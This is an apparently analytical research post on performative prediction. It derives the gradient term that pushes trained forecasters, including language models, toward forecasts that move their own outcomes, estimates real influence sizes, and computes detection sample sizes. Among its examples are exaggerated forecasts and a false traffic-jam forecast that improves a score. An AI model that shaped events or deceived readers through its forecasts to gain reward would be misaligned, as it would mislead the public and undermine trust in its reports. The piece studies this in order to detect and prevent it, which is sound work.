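# When Each Forecast Barely Moves Its Outcome: Signal and Noise in the Training Push Toward Influence

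## How a forecast's effect on its outcome can enter training

A forecasting model is a program, today usually a language model, that assigns probabilities to future events. Developers train one by giving it many questions, comparing its forecasts with what happened, and adjusting the model so that later forecasts score better. Public forecasts can affect the events they predict, although the usual theory behind this method assumes they don't. Suppose a model publishes a forecast of 90% that a bill will pass. Some undecided legislators might conclude that the bill will pass anyway and vote for it, which would slightly raise the true chance of passage. The forecast could also lower that chance slightly if the bill's supporters relax and stop calling their representatives. In both cases, the model's score depends partly on how the forecast affected the vote. Researchers call such forecasts *performative*.

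A *forecast* here means a single probability p for an event that either happens (1) or does not (0). *Resolution* is the moment the outcome becomes known, and the word also refers to a single answered forecast used in training. A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. One example is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the two, which comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a paper on checking weather forecasts. Training systems commonly use the negative of this score as the reward, so that higher is better. A 90% forecast that a bill will pass gets a reward of −0.01 if the bill passes and −0.81 if it fails.

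A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster who believes the chance is q can expect no better score than the one for reporting q. It is *strictly proper* if every other report scores worse on average, as is true of the negative Brier score. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected Brier score into two parts:

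(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The left part is the forecast's error, and the right part is the event's unpredictability, which is largest at q = 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. If q does not depend on p, the forecast cannot change the right part, and the best forecast is p = q. Most work on scoring rules takes that independence for granted. Boeken and colleagues found a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes the forecaster cannot influence the event.

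Once q depends on p, each forecast has its own true probability. A *fixed point* is a forecast that equals the true probability of the event once that forecast is public. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) retells an argument, published in 1954 by Grunberg and Modigliani and separately by Simon, that a fixed point exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Plotted against the forecast, the true probability is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a unit square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal, at least once. There can be several fixed points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%.

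### The two terms

For small effects a straight line is a reasonable approximation, and it has only one fixed point:

q(p) = p* + α(p − p*)

Here p* is the fixed point and α is the *influence slope*. With α = 0.01, raising the published forecast by 10 points raises the true probability by 0.1 point. Oesterheld and colleagues use this model in their simulations. Chan (2022) also uses it, under the name *drift*, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. Both keep α between 0 and 1, which makes the influence self-fulfilling. A negative α makes it self-defeating, as with the supporters who relax.

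The *gradient* of the reward is its slope with respect to whatever training can adjust, and gradient training takes repeated small steps uphill. To find which way a step moves the forecast, start from the expected reward:

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²

Raise p slightly and two things change. With q held still, the forecast's error changes, which contributes a slope of 2(q − p). But q also moves, by α for each unit of p. A rise in q makes the reward −(1 − p)² more likely and the reward −p² less likely, a gain of p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1 per unit of q. Together:

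slope = 2(q − p) + α(2p − 1)

The *accuracy term*, 2(q − p), moves the forecast toward the true probability. The *influence term*, α(2p − 1), does not depend on the error. When α is positive, the effect is self-fulfilling, and the term pushes forecasts above 50% up and forecasts below 50% down. When α is negative, it pushes forecasts toward 50%.

The reason is the part of the score that comes from an event's unpredictability. Even a perfect forecaster receives an average penalty of 0.09 on a 90% event and 0.25 on a 50% event. Anything that brings an event closer to certainty lowers this penalty. Exaggerated forecasts do this when influence is self-fulfilling, and hedged forecasts do it when influence is self-defeating. Boeken and colleagues give a blunter example involving traffic. If jams on one route are hard to predict, a forecaster can improve its score by falsely announcing a terrible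 jam there, because drivers switch to a more predictable route and the false forecast is never tested.

In the bill example, if the fixed point is 90% and α = 0.01, the accuracy term at 90% is zero and the influence term is 0.008. The slope at the honest forecast is therefore 0.008 rather than zero. As the forecast rises above 90%, the accuracy term offsets more of the influence term, until the two cancel at about 90.4%.

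Chan showed that the problem is not peculiar to the Brier score. In Chan's model an expert earns f(p) if the event happens and f(1 − p) if it does not, and also faces an audit whose expected cost grows with the gap between the report and the original probability. For any strictly proper rule of this form, the slope at the honest report is α times f(p) − f(1 − p), which is zero only at 50%. The audit cannot cancel it, because the audit's cost is flat at exactly that point. Heavier penalties shrink the exaggeration without removing it. (Set the audit cost to zero in Chan's derivative for the quadratic rule, and the two terms above come out.)

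Chan also computed numerically which reports pay best under three common rules. Under drift, experts over-forecast events with probabilities above 50% and under-forecast those below it. The pattern reversed in a second model, *reversion*, in which extreme forecasts pull the event's probability back toward 50%. Chan proposed paying a constant fee and relying on the audit alone, but conceded that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

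### What lets the influence term into training

Chan's expert knows how the world reacts and uses that knowledge to calculate the best report. Training can push a model toward influence without such knowledge if the model's updates contain the influence term, which requires two conditions. The forecast must be public before its outcome settles (the *publication condition*), and the update must credit the sampled forecast with the reward that followed (the *credit condition*).

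Training on questions that have already resolved does not meet the publication condition. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the negative Brier score on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and added 100,000 synthetic questions in a larger run. They call the training online, meaning that the model saw each question once, in chronological order, but the answers were already on record. The model's output could not change them, so α was zero by construction. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a more recent forecasting agent, also draws its training questions from resolved events. In an earlier write-up of their work with Oesterheld, Treutlein and Hudson give this as a reason why a model trained on historical data may never learn to optimise outcomes through its predictions,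 since doing so does not increase its reward in training.

The live system in *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because its agents make their forecasts before the outcomes occur. At 20:00 each day they forecast events due to resolve the next day, and at 20:30 the next evening the system fetches the outcomes and computes the rewards. However, the training loop stores the forecasts and has no step that publishes them, so it gives them no way to reach people and influence something like a vote.

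Even when readers see the forecasts first, the simplest way to learn from the results fails the credit condition. It treats each recorded outcome Y as a fixed label and moves the forecast toward it, although the forecast may well have changed Y. With Y held fixed, the slope of the reward is 2(Y − p), and its average is 2(q − p), which is the accuracy term alone. Oesterheld and colleagues trace the difference to the order of two operations, since the average of the scores' slopes is not the slope of the average score. Following the average of the slopes leads to fixed points under suitable conditions, while following the slope of the average score leads toward the forecast with the highest expected score, taking into account its influence on the outcome.

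The same split applies beyond forecasting. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, divide the gradient of a deployed model's loss into an ordinary part and a part for the shift in data that the model causes. Repeated gradient descent on fresh data uses only the ordinary part. For language-model forecasters, the split roughly matches the difference between two training methods that Xu et al. (2026) contrast in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. Supervised fine-tuning fits labelled targets, while reinforcement learning optimises the expected reward of sampled outputs.

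Reinforcement learning typically relies on a *score-function update*, also called REINFORCE or policy gradient. (*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) credits the name REINFORCE to a 1992 paper by Williams. "Score function" is a statistical term for the slope of a log-probability and is unrelated to scoring rules.) The model samples a forecast with some random variation and receives a reward, and the update makes that forecast more likely if the reward was high. Write P for the published forecast, μ for the model's average forecast on the question, and τ for the *exploration spread*, the standard deviation of the variation. If the variation is normal, the update to μ is proportional to reward × (P − μ)/τ². *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) explains that this type of estimator ignores the slope of the reward and has high variance as a result. Because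 the update depends only on the size of the reward, it also lets influence enter training. A rise in reward has the same effect on the update whether the forecast was accurate or moved the event.

If the published forecast for the bill is 92%, the true probability becomes 90.02% and the expected reward is −0.09023. If it is 88%, the true probability becomes 89.98% and the expected reward is −0.09055. Both forecasts miss by 1.98 points, so the whole difference in expected reward, 0.00032, comes from influence. Dividing that by the 4-point gap between the forecasts (0.04) gives 0.008, the influence term from before. Averaged over many samples, the update follows both terms, consistent with Oesterheld and colleagues' remark that policy gradients would optimise for the highest expected score after influence.

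A score-function update meets the credit condition only if its random variation reaches the readers. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes one scheme that adds noise to a model's outputs and rewards the perturbed forecast, and another that samples an answer from the forecast and, on average, follows half the gradient of the Brier score. If readers saw only the unperturbed forecast, the event could not respond to the noise or the sampled answer, so either scheme would train the model only for accuracy.

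Influence can also fail to enter training in a subtler way under GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Han and colleagues used and Turtel and colleagues tested. GRPO samples several forecasts on one question (four in both projects), scores them all against the same outcome and favours those that beat the group's average. Suppose readers see one of the four forecasts. Its effect on the event changes all four rewards equally on average, because they share the outcome. A short calculation, which neither paper makes, shows that subtracting the group average then cancels the influence term exactly and leaves three quarters of the accuracy term. GRPO therefore favours the forecast closest to the outcome, whether or not that forecast changed it. The influence term survives if the baseline subtracted from each reward does not depend on that particular outcome, for instance if it is an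 average over earlier resolutions.

Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which makes the cancellation approximate. This division can also make forecasts more extreme, which is easy to mistake for influence. Without other safeguards, Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of their model's predictions were within 10 points of 0% or 100%, compared with 7.9% when they dropped the division. Both runs used questions that had already resolved, so a drift toward extreme forecasts is not by itself evidence that a model has learned to move events.

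Influence can also re-enter training through selection. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a search judging learning algorithms by accumulated score would favour those that scored well after their forecasts had influenced the outcomes, even if a fixed-label update looked safe on its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that closes both routes. In its *consequence-invariant* training, a model's deployed outputs may not generate training gradients, and the outcomes of deployment may not shape the choice of later models.

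When both conditions hold, the influence term is proportional to α, so the push halves if readers react half as strongly, but the randomness of the outcome does not shrink. For a forecast of 90%, the reward is −0.01 nine times in ten and −0.81 one time in ten, which gives a standard deviation of 0.24. With α = 0.01, publishing 95% instead of 90% changes the expected reward through influence by about 0.0004, roughly one six-hundredth of that standard deviation. With α = 0.001, the fraction is about one six-thousandth. Yet on a question like this one, the push is always in the same direction, while the noise varies in direction. The formula alone does not make clear whether the push or the noise will determine where a long training run ends up.

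## How far forecasts have been measured to move outcomes

The α of 0.01 in the bill example was an illustration. Real values depend on who reads a forecast and what those readers can do about the event. A forecast has no effect on tomorrow's rain, it might shift an election slightly, and the order of search results strongly affects which one a person chooses. There seems to be no published measurement of α for an AI forecaster. But researchers have measured how other predictions, rankings and arguments change what people do, and some of those results can be converted into rough values of α.

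### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of this kind of influence for digital platforms. Record some data z(u) about each person u on a platform, such as hours of video watched. Write z_f(u) for the same person's data if the platform took some action f, such as deploying a different predictive model. *Performative power*, P, is the average expected difference between the two, for whichever available action makes it largest:

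P = max over f of the average over u of E[distance(z(u), z_f(u))]

For yes-or-no events, the distance can be defined as 1 if the outcome flips and 0 if it doesn't. P is then the largest share of outcomes that the platform could flip. If α = 0.01, even a 100-point change in every forecast flips only about one outcome in a hundred, so P is at most about 0.01.

Hardt and Jagadeesan's team uses P, a firm's performative power, to compare two ways of making a predictor more accurate. A firm can *learn*, by fitting its model to past data, or *steer*, by choosing a model partly for the data it will produce. The team proved that steering can lower the average loss by at most 4LP more than learning does, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. A firm with little performative power therefore gains little more from steering than from learning, and the team suggests that it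 might be better off with ordinary supervised learning.

For the Brier score, flipping an outcome changes the score by at most 1, so L = 1 and the limit at α = 0.01 is 0.04. The actual gain in the straight-line model is far smaller. A short calculation gives it as

gain = α²(2p* − 1)² / (4 − 8α)

For the bill with a fixed point of 90%, publishing the highest-scoring forecast of 90.4% improves the expected score by about 0.000016. Because the formula squares α, cutting the influence to a tenth cuts the gain to a hundredth, while the influence term falls only to a tenth. A company deciding whether to steer would look at the gain, but gradient training follows the slope. The theorem shows that a weak forecaster gains little by steering, not that training won't push it to steer.

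Competition also reduces each firm's effect. In one model, each person picks one of C firms at random, so each firm has 1/C of a monopoly's effect. If the firms act together, their effects add up again. By the same reasoning, a forecaster that one reader in ten follows has about a tenth of the α it would have if everyone followed it, although the effects add up when many people rely on the same model.

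### A forecast about one student

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from schools. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. Schools could look up each student's score and a label of low, moderate or high risk. The department wanted the forecasts to be self-defeating, since schools were supposed to help the students labeled high risk.

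Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, tested whether students' risk labels affected their graduation rates. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, against 83% of moderate-risk and just under 70% of high-risk students, but these groups differed in many ways besides their labels. The researchers therefore used a *regression discontinuity design*. The system set the label by checking the score, with a margin of about 3 points either way, against a cutoff of 78.5%. Students just above and just below a boundary were nearly alike but received different labels, so a jump in graduation rates at the boundary estimates the label's effect.

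Among 1,888 students within a point of the boundary between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Among 2,746 students at the boundary between low and moderate risk, the moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 percentage points (−2.7 to 7.1).

To turn this into α, divide the change in the outcome by the change in the forecast. The outcome is easy, but the forecast could mean two things:

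- **The label.** Suppose a school counsellor takes a label to mean the graduation rate of its group. Moving from moderate to high risk then lowers the forecast from 83% to 70%, and α = 4.8/(−13), or about −0.37. The confidence interval becomes −0.89 to 0.15. The step from low to moderate gives 2.2/(−14), about −0.16.
- **The score.** Lowering a score from 100% to 0% takes a student across both boundaries. If both effects held for every student, this would raise the chance of graduating by 7.0 points, for an average α of −0.07.

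The straight-line model fails under the second reading. If only the label matters, most small changes in the score have no effect, but a tiny change across a boundary has a large one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) uses a more general setup, in which the outcome's distribution can depend on the published forecast in any way, including with jumps. When there are jumps, a single α is at best an average over the students and forecast changes being considered.

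Both confidence intervals include zero, so Perdomo and colleagues could not rule out that the labels did nothing. But the study was too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. The interval implies a standard error of about 3.5 points, so even if the true effect were exactly 4.8 points, such a study would reach the usual 5% significance level only about 28% of the time. An α of −0.01 would have moved graduation by 0.13 points across the 13-point gap, far too little for this study to detect.

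How schools used the labels is also unclear. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record how schools responded. A label that automatically triggered tutoring might have a much larger effect.

The system also met the publication condition but not the credit condition. Each year the department trained new models on data from earlier students, including some whose schools had seen their scores, but it treated the recorded outcomes as fixed labels.

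### Election forecasts

Election forecasts reach many more people, but each reader has only one vote. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) used a game to study how forecasts affect turnout. In each of five rounds, 1,171 participants were randomly assigned to one of two teams and saw a randomly chosen chance that their team would win. Each participant then decided whether to pay $1 to vote. Members of the winning team gained $2, and members of the losing team lost $2.

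People voted less when the result looked settled. Over 5,845 trials, a forecast chance of winning 20 points away from even lowered voting by 3.4 points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.1). Participants also saw a projected vote share between 40% and 60%, but the researchers detected no effect of its distance from an even split. The estimated slope for vote share was −0.13, close to the −0.17 for the chance of winning, but it was much less certain, partly because the projected shares varied over a narrower range.

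The forecast is about who wins, so converting this turnout result into a value of α takes more steps. If supporters of both candidates stay home at the same rate, the winner doesn't change and α is zero. The researchers found no evidence in the game that being ahead had a different effect from being behind, which suggests an α near zero. However, they argue that real forecasts may hurt the leading candidate more. In a separate survey of 4,151 people, showing the chance of winning instead of the vote share made respondents more certain of the result, especially when their preferred candidate was ahead.

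An extreme case gives an idea of how large α could get:

1. Suppose only the leader's supporters react, and all of them react as people did in the game. Raising the forecast by 20 points then lowers their turnout from, say, 60% to 56.6%.
2. A leader who was heading for 53.7% of the vote now gets about 52.2%.
3. In the survey's hypothetical race, a projected vote share of 55% meant an 87% chance of winning. This implies a standard deviation of about 4.4 points in the vote share. Near an 80% chance of winning, each point of vote share is then worth about 6 points of probability.
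4. The leader's chance therefore drops by about 9 points, and α is about −9/20, or −0.45.

In a real election most voters don't study forecasts, and supporters of the trailing candidate react too. If one voter in ten reacted as in the game, and the difference between the two camps' reactions were a tenth of the full effect, α would be about −0.005. Both fractions are guesses. A range from 0 to −0.05 seems reasonable for a famous forecaster, and a little-known one would have less influence.

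Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories in which turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. They also cite experiments on messages about how close a race was. Telephone calls had a substantial effect on the people they reached, while postcards had no detectable effect. Nobody could check who had read the postcards, so the postcard result is weak evidence about people who do read a forecast.

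The same forecast can have very different values of α for different questions. On election night in 2018, an error in forecasting site FiveThirtyEight's live model briefly put the Republicans' chance of keeping the House of Representatives at about 60%. Their odds on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50%, and US government bond yields briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Voting was already over in much of the country, so the forecast could not have affected the House result much, but α could have been large for a question about PredictIt's odds that evening.

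### When the reader decides the outcome

Influence is easiest to measure when the person who sees a prediction also determines the outcome. A search engine, for example, ranks results by what it predicts the user will want, and the user who sees the ranking decides what to click. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) used a purpose-built browser extension to randomly rearrange search results before users saw them. The study collected 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google, from 85 participants over five months, and analyzed 45,625 of those clicks.

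Swapping the first two results cut the share of clicks on the original top result from 43% to 24%. Moving it to third place lowered its share by 27 points. The top result normally gets more clicks partly because it is more relevant, but random swaps separate the effect of its position from that of its relevance.

A rank has no probability attached, so α can't be calculated exactly. But the swap changed clicks by 19 points, and a probability can't change by more than 100, so the average α over the change was at least 0.19. It was probably well above that, because moving down one place surely implies a much smaller change of forecast. The sign is positive, since the first result got the most clicks on average in every arrangement the researchers tried. If a system scored rankings by the clicks they produced, several different rankings would therefore score as roughly correct, like the several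 fixed points in the bank-run example. Code suggestions in programming tools such as Cursor are similar, because the programmer who sees a suggestion decides whether to keep it.

These numbers measure the effect on one user's click. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the effect of position also gives a lower limit on a platform's performative power over all its users, provided that what one user sees doesn't affect what another does.

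How far a chatbot's argument moves people depends heavily on whether they pay attention to it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an eight-week field experiment with 3,160 people (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

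Neither chatbot published a forecast, so the experiment didn't measure α. But if raising a forecast from 0% to 100% changed readers' views as much as the eight weeks of covert argument did, α for those views would be 0.01. If it changed them as much as the open conversation did, α would be 0.21. A number alone usually persuades less than an argument, so both figures are probably too high for an ordinary forecast.

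*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found in 18,978 conversations that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. In one experiment, the AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world, because there is no sign of it there even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology. That is a good reason to doubt that effects like the 21-point shift are common, but a much weaker reason to put α at exactly zero, since nobody would notice an effect of a tenth of a point without looking for it.

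### Markets and manipulation

Prediction markets publish probabilities that many people see, and they also give traders a reason to directly change the outcome so they win their bets. An α for market prices would measure only how people respond to the published price.

The clearest recent case is of the second kind. Bulusu (2026), in *Prediction markets can be manipulative with shorter trading horizons, study finds*, reports that researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University found unusual trading in bitcoin itself when Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts settled. The researchers attribute this to people moving the price to profit from their bets. Santa Clara University's *Prediction markets news reporting and ethical stakes* similarly describes bettors trying to influence outcomes or pressing journalists to confirm or deny events. Neither case gives a value for α, because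 the traders acted on the event directly rather than through the published probability.

The effect of prediction market prices on voters is still unknown. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* summarises a researcher named Hall's review of past manipulation attempts, which found that manipulating a market is not easy and that it's unclear whether a distorted price would sway enough voters to decide an election.

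### Plausible values

The table compares the estimates, and its last column shows what each α would mean for a forecast whose fixed point is 80%. Setting the slope from the straight-line model to zero gives the highest-scoring forecast as p* + α(2p* − 1)/(2 − 4α), as long as α is below 0.5 and the result is no more than 100%.

| Event | Evidence | Rough α | Best-paying forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
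| Rain tomorrow | No way for the forecast to affect it | 0 | 80% |
| Election result | Voting game of Westwood and colleagues, with guesses about attention and asymmetry | 0 to −0.05 | 78.6% to 80% |
| A reader's policy view | Covert arguments in the eight-week experiment, treated as a 100-point change | 0.01 or less | 80.3% or less |
| A student's graduation | School labels studied by Perdomo and colleagues; zero not ruled out | −0.07 to −0.37 | 73.6% to 78.2% |
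| A click on a search result | Random swaps by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues | 0.19 or more | 89% or more |

Zero is a safe estimate of a forecast's effect on tomorrow's weather, but a storm forecast can affect related outcomes, such as whether an airline cancels a flight. Perdomo also notes that climate forecasts shape policies that affect later weather, though over a far longer period than most forecasting questions cover.

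For most public events, then, 0.01 is a fairly high value for a single forecaster, and 0.001 is just as plausible. If a forecast changes by 20 points, the effects on the event's probability under these two values differ by less than 0.2 points, too little for any of these studies to detect. The difference matters in training because a weaker push takes many more resolved forecasts to distinguish from noise.

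## How many resolved forecasts it takes to detect a small effect

For a 90% forecast with α = 0.01, moving the published number by 5 points changes the expected reward through influence by about one six-hundredth of the reward's standard deviation. Averaging n independent rewards keeps the expected value the same but divides the standard deviation by √n. After 600², or 360,000, resolutions, the influence term is therefore about as large as the standard error of its estimate, for a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1. With α = 0.001, the influence term is ten times smaller, so reaching the same ratio takes 36 million resolutions.

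More generally, suppose a model's published forecasts vary randomly with exploration spread τ, and the event's probability at the average forecast is q. The count is then

n = q(1 − q) / (α²τ²)

This is a textbook calculation applied to forecasting, and two published results on detecting feedback reduce to it.

### Two groups of bills

The formula is easiest to understand when the random variation takes only two values. For example, a very large number of bills might each have a fixed point of 90%, with a coin flip deciding whether the model publishes 85% or 95% for each bill, so τ = 0.05. With α = 0.01, bills pass 89.95% of the time after the lower forecast and 90.05% of the time after the higher one.

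Among 360,000 bills, about 180,000 get each forecast. On average, 180 more bills pass in the group with the higher forecast. The difference between the groups also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 180, so at this sample size the effect of the forecasts is as large as the typical chance variation.

In general, measuring an event's frequency to within a margin δ takes about q(1 − q)/δ² observations. Here δ is ατ, the typical change in the event's probability, which is 0.05 of a percentage point. The table uses q = 0.9 and τ = 0.05 throughout.

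| α | Resolutions for a ratio of 1 | Resolutions for a ratio of 2 | Time to reach 1 at 1,000 resolutions a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3,600 | 14,400 | 4 days |
| 0.01 | 360,000 | 1.44 million | 1 year |
| 0.001 | 36 million | 144 million | 99 years |
| 0.0001 | 3.6 billion | 14.4 billion | 9,900 years |

A ratio of 1 is weak evidence, since an estimate is at least one standard error from zero about a third of the time even when α is zero. Reaching two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, takes four times as many resolutions.

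The closest published formula is in *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026), which proposes a test for whether predictions change outcomes. The test randomly assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 and compares the two groups' outcomes. The formula gives the sample size at which a standard test reaches significance at the 5% level. For forecasts of 85% and 95% with α = 0.01, that is 3.84 times the count above, or about 1.4 million resolutions in total. At that size, the *expected* difference only just reaches the threshold, so a test would miss the effect about half the time. Catching it 80% of the time takes about 2.8 million resolutions.

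Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term *regions of indistinguishability* for effects too small to detect with a given number of predictions. In their simulations, even 10,000 predictions per group were not enough to reliably detect the smallest differences. For an event with a probability near 90%, the smallest detectable difference at that sample size is about 0.8 percentage points under their formula. Because they compare predictions of 0 and 1, this corresponds to an α of 0.008. If the forecasts were 85% and 95% instead, only an α above about 0.08 would be detectable with the same number of predictions.

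More variation in the forecasts therefore greatly reduces the number needed. Doubling τ to 0.1 cuts the count at α = 0.01 from 360,000 to 90,000. However, random variation also makes forecasts less accurate, lowering the average reward by about τ² per forecast. The total loss over the experiment is q(1 − q)/α², or 900 units of Brier score, regardless of τ. The forecast with the highest expected reward improves the expected score by only 0.000016, so a forecaster would need about 55 million more forecasts to recover that loss. Nobody would run such an experiment just to raise a score, but reinforcement learning varies a model's forecasts anyway and so produces evidence about influence as a by-product.

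The number of resolved forecasts needed also depends on the event. With the same α and τ, a 50% event needs a million. A 99% event has less noise but leaves no room for 5-point variations in both directions, and with half-point variations it needs about 4 million. Clicks on search results, with an α of at least 0.19, would need fewer than 3,000.

### From outcomes to rewards

To estimate α, an analyst would regress the outcomes on the random part of each forecast. The standard error of the estimated slope is √(q(1 − q)) / (τ√n), and setting it equal to α and solving for n gives the number of resolved forecasts needed. A score-function update uses rewards instead of outcomes, so it isn't obvious that the same number applies.

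It does, because of the way the outcome enters the Brier score. With P for the published forecast and Y for the outcome, the reward is

−(Y − P)² = −P² + Y(2P − 1)

The outcome appears only in the second part, where it is multiplied by 2P − 1, or about 0.8 for a forecast near 90%. This factor is the same whether influence or chance changed the outcome. It shrinks the signal from 0.01 to 0.008 and the reward's noise from 0.30 to 0.24, so their ratio stays the same.

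The match is not quite exact because the factor varies slightly with the forecast. For normally distributed variation, a fuller calculation gives about 377,000 resolutions at α = 0.01 if the update subtracts the expected reward, and 437,000 if it subtracts nothing. This calculation ignores that a few forecasts would exceed 100%. The match fails near 50%. α can still be estimated from outcomes there, but the influence term is zero at 50%, so the Brier score gives training no push to detect.

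### A forecast that never varies

Detecting the effect requires the model to publish different forecasts for questions that are otherwise alike. Suppose it always publishes 90% for a certain kind of bill, and 90% of those bills pass. The forecasts may have no effect, or α may be 0.5, in which case only 85% would have passed after a forecast of 80%. The record would look the same either way, however long it is.

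Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved more generally that if a prediction is a fixed function of a case's features, the data alone cannot separate the effect of the prediction from the direct effect of the features. They compared this to a regression on two perfectly correlated inputs, where any split of the effect between them fits equally well.

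They also studied the problem with census data, to which they added simulated effects of predictions on outcomes. With 200,000 examples and a fixed predictor, a model that received the predictions as an extra input did not learn their effect. When the researchers switched to a different predictor, the model did worse than one without that input. Adding random noise to the predictions solved the problem, but that noise was as large as the natural noise in the outcomes. In the bill example, the variation in forecasts is a sixth as large as the noise in outcomes, so 200,000 resolved forecasts would estimate an α of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.013.

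Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang proved that an analyst can still recover the effect without randomness if the predictor is a more complicated function of the features than their direct relationship to the outcome is, or if it gives only a few distinct values. With distinct values, nearly identical cases can get different predictions, as happened at the cutoffs for Wisconsin's risk labels. A forecaster that rounds to the nearest 5 points creates many small jumps like these. If everything else changes smoothly across the jumps, the rounding works like a τ of about 1.4 points, and detecting α = 0.01 takes about 4.3 million resolved forecasts. This would help an analyst who has the unrounded forecasts, but it would not add an influence term to a score-function update, which uses only variation that the model samples.

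### Adding noise to a live system

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues at Stanford and Google, 2014) presents a practical test that uses random variation to detect feedback in large systems where many classifiers feed into one another. In a simplified example, a search engine predicts which results are newsworthy, partly from how often people click on them. If it features the results that score well, people click on them more, and their scores rise further. In a large system, nobody knows every path for such feedback, so engineers can't simply switch each one off and see what changes.

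Their method adds a small random amount to each prediction before the system uses it, then checks whether the model's *next* prediction for the same case moves with that amount. Because the added noise is independent of everything else, it can affect the next prediction only through the outside world, so the test detects feedback without needing a theory of how the feedback occurs.

In the simplest version, feedback is a straight line with slope β, which an ordinary regression on the noise can estimate. Wager and colleagues proved that for large n the variance of this estimate is approximately

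(variance of the next prediction) / (n × variance of the added noise)

Precision thus depends on the ratio of added noise to natural noise. Replacing the next prediction with an event's outcome, β with α, and the added noise with τ gives the count at the start of this section.

Another of their theorems gives a better method. Today's prediction usually predicts tomorrow's well, so most of the variation in tomorrow's prediction is predictable. Subtracting the expected value leaves only the unexplained part as noise. If that part has the same variance in every case, no other linear unbiased method is more precise. They also extended the method to feedback that curves or jumps by fitting a flexible curve.

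Their pilot used a classifier from a working search engine, but the feedback was artificial. The researchers took about 100,000 historical records, using half to fit the model and half to simulate feedback over five time periods. They created the feedback with about half a dozen rules, which raised certain features of a case if those features and the previous prediction were already high. The added noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). They deliberately chose rules that broke the method's assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction, but the method still recovered the approximate shape of the feedback.

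At a prediction of 90%, noise of 0.1 in log-odds is only about 0.9 of a percentage point. If forecasts of the bill varied this little, detecting the effect would take about 11 million resolutions at α = 0.01. The pilot needed far fewer cases partly because it measured a prediction, which changes gradually and which the previous prediction largely explains, whereas a bill either passes or fails. Wager and colleagues conclude that the artificial noise can generally be smaller than the natural noise, but for yes-or-no events this holds only with enough resolutions to compensate.

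### Reducing the noise

The standard way to reduce noise in reinforcement learning is to subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected reward, from the actual reward. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its baseline lowered the variance of the gradient in every task tested. For the bill, the expected reward is −0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so subtracting the expected reward only reduces the number of resolved forecasts needed from 437,000 to 377,000. A group average like GRPO's would not help, because it cancels the influence term too.

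Spreading the samples over many questions also helps. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of samples and a given baseline, the gradient's variance is lowest when each sample comes from a different prompt. This matters even more for outcomes, since several samples on one question share a single resolution.

A better prediction of the outcome can remove more noise, for the same reason as in the theorem about subtracting the expected value. Suppose four-fifths of the 90% bills have a 99% chance of passing and the rest have a 54% chance. Telling the two groups apart would reduce the average outcome variance from 0.09 to 0.058, and the number of resolved forecasts needed from 360,000 to about 230,000.

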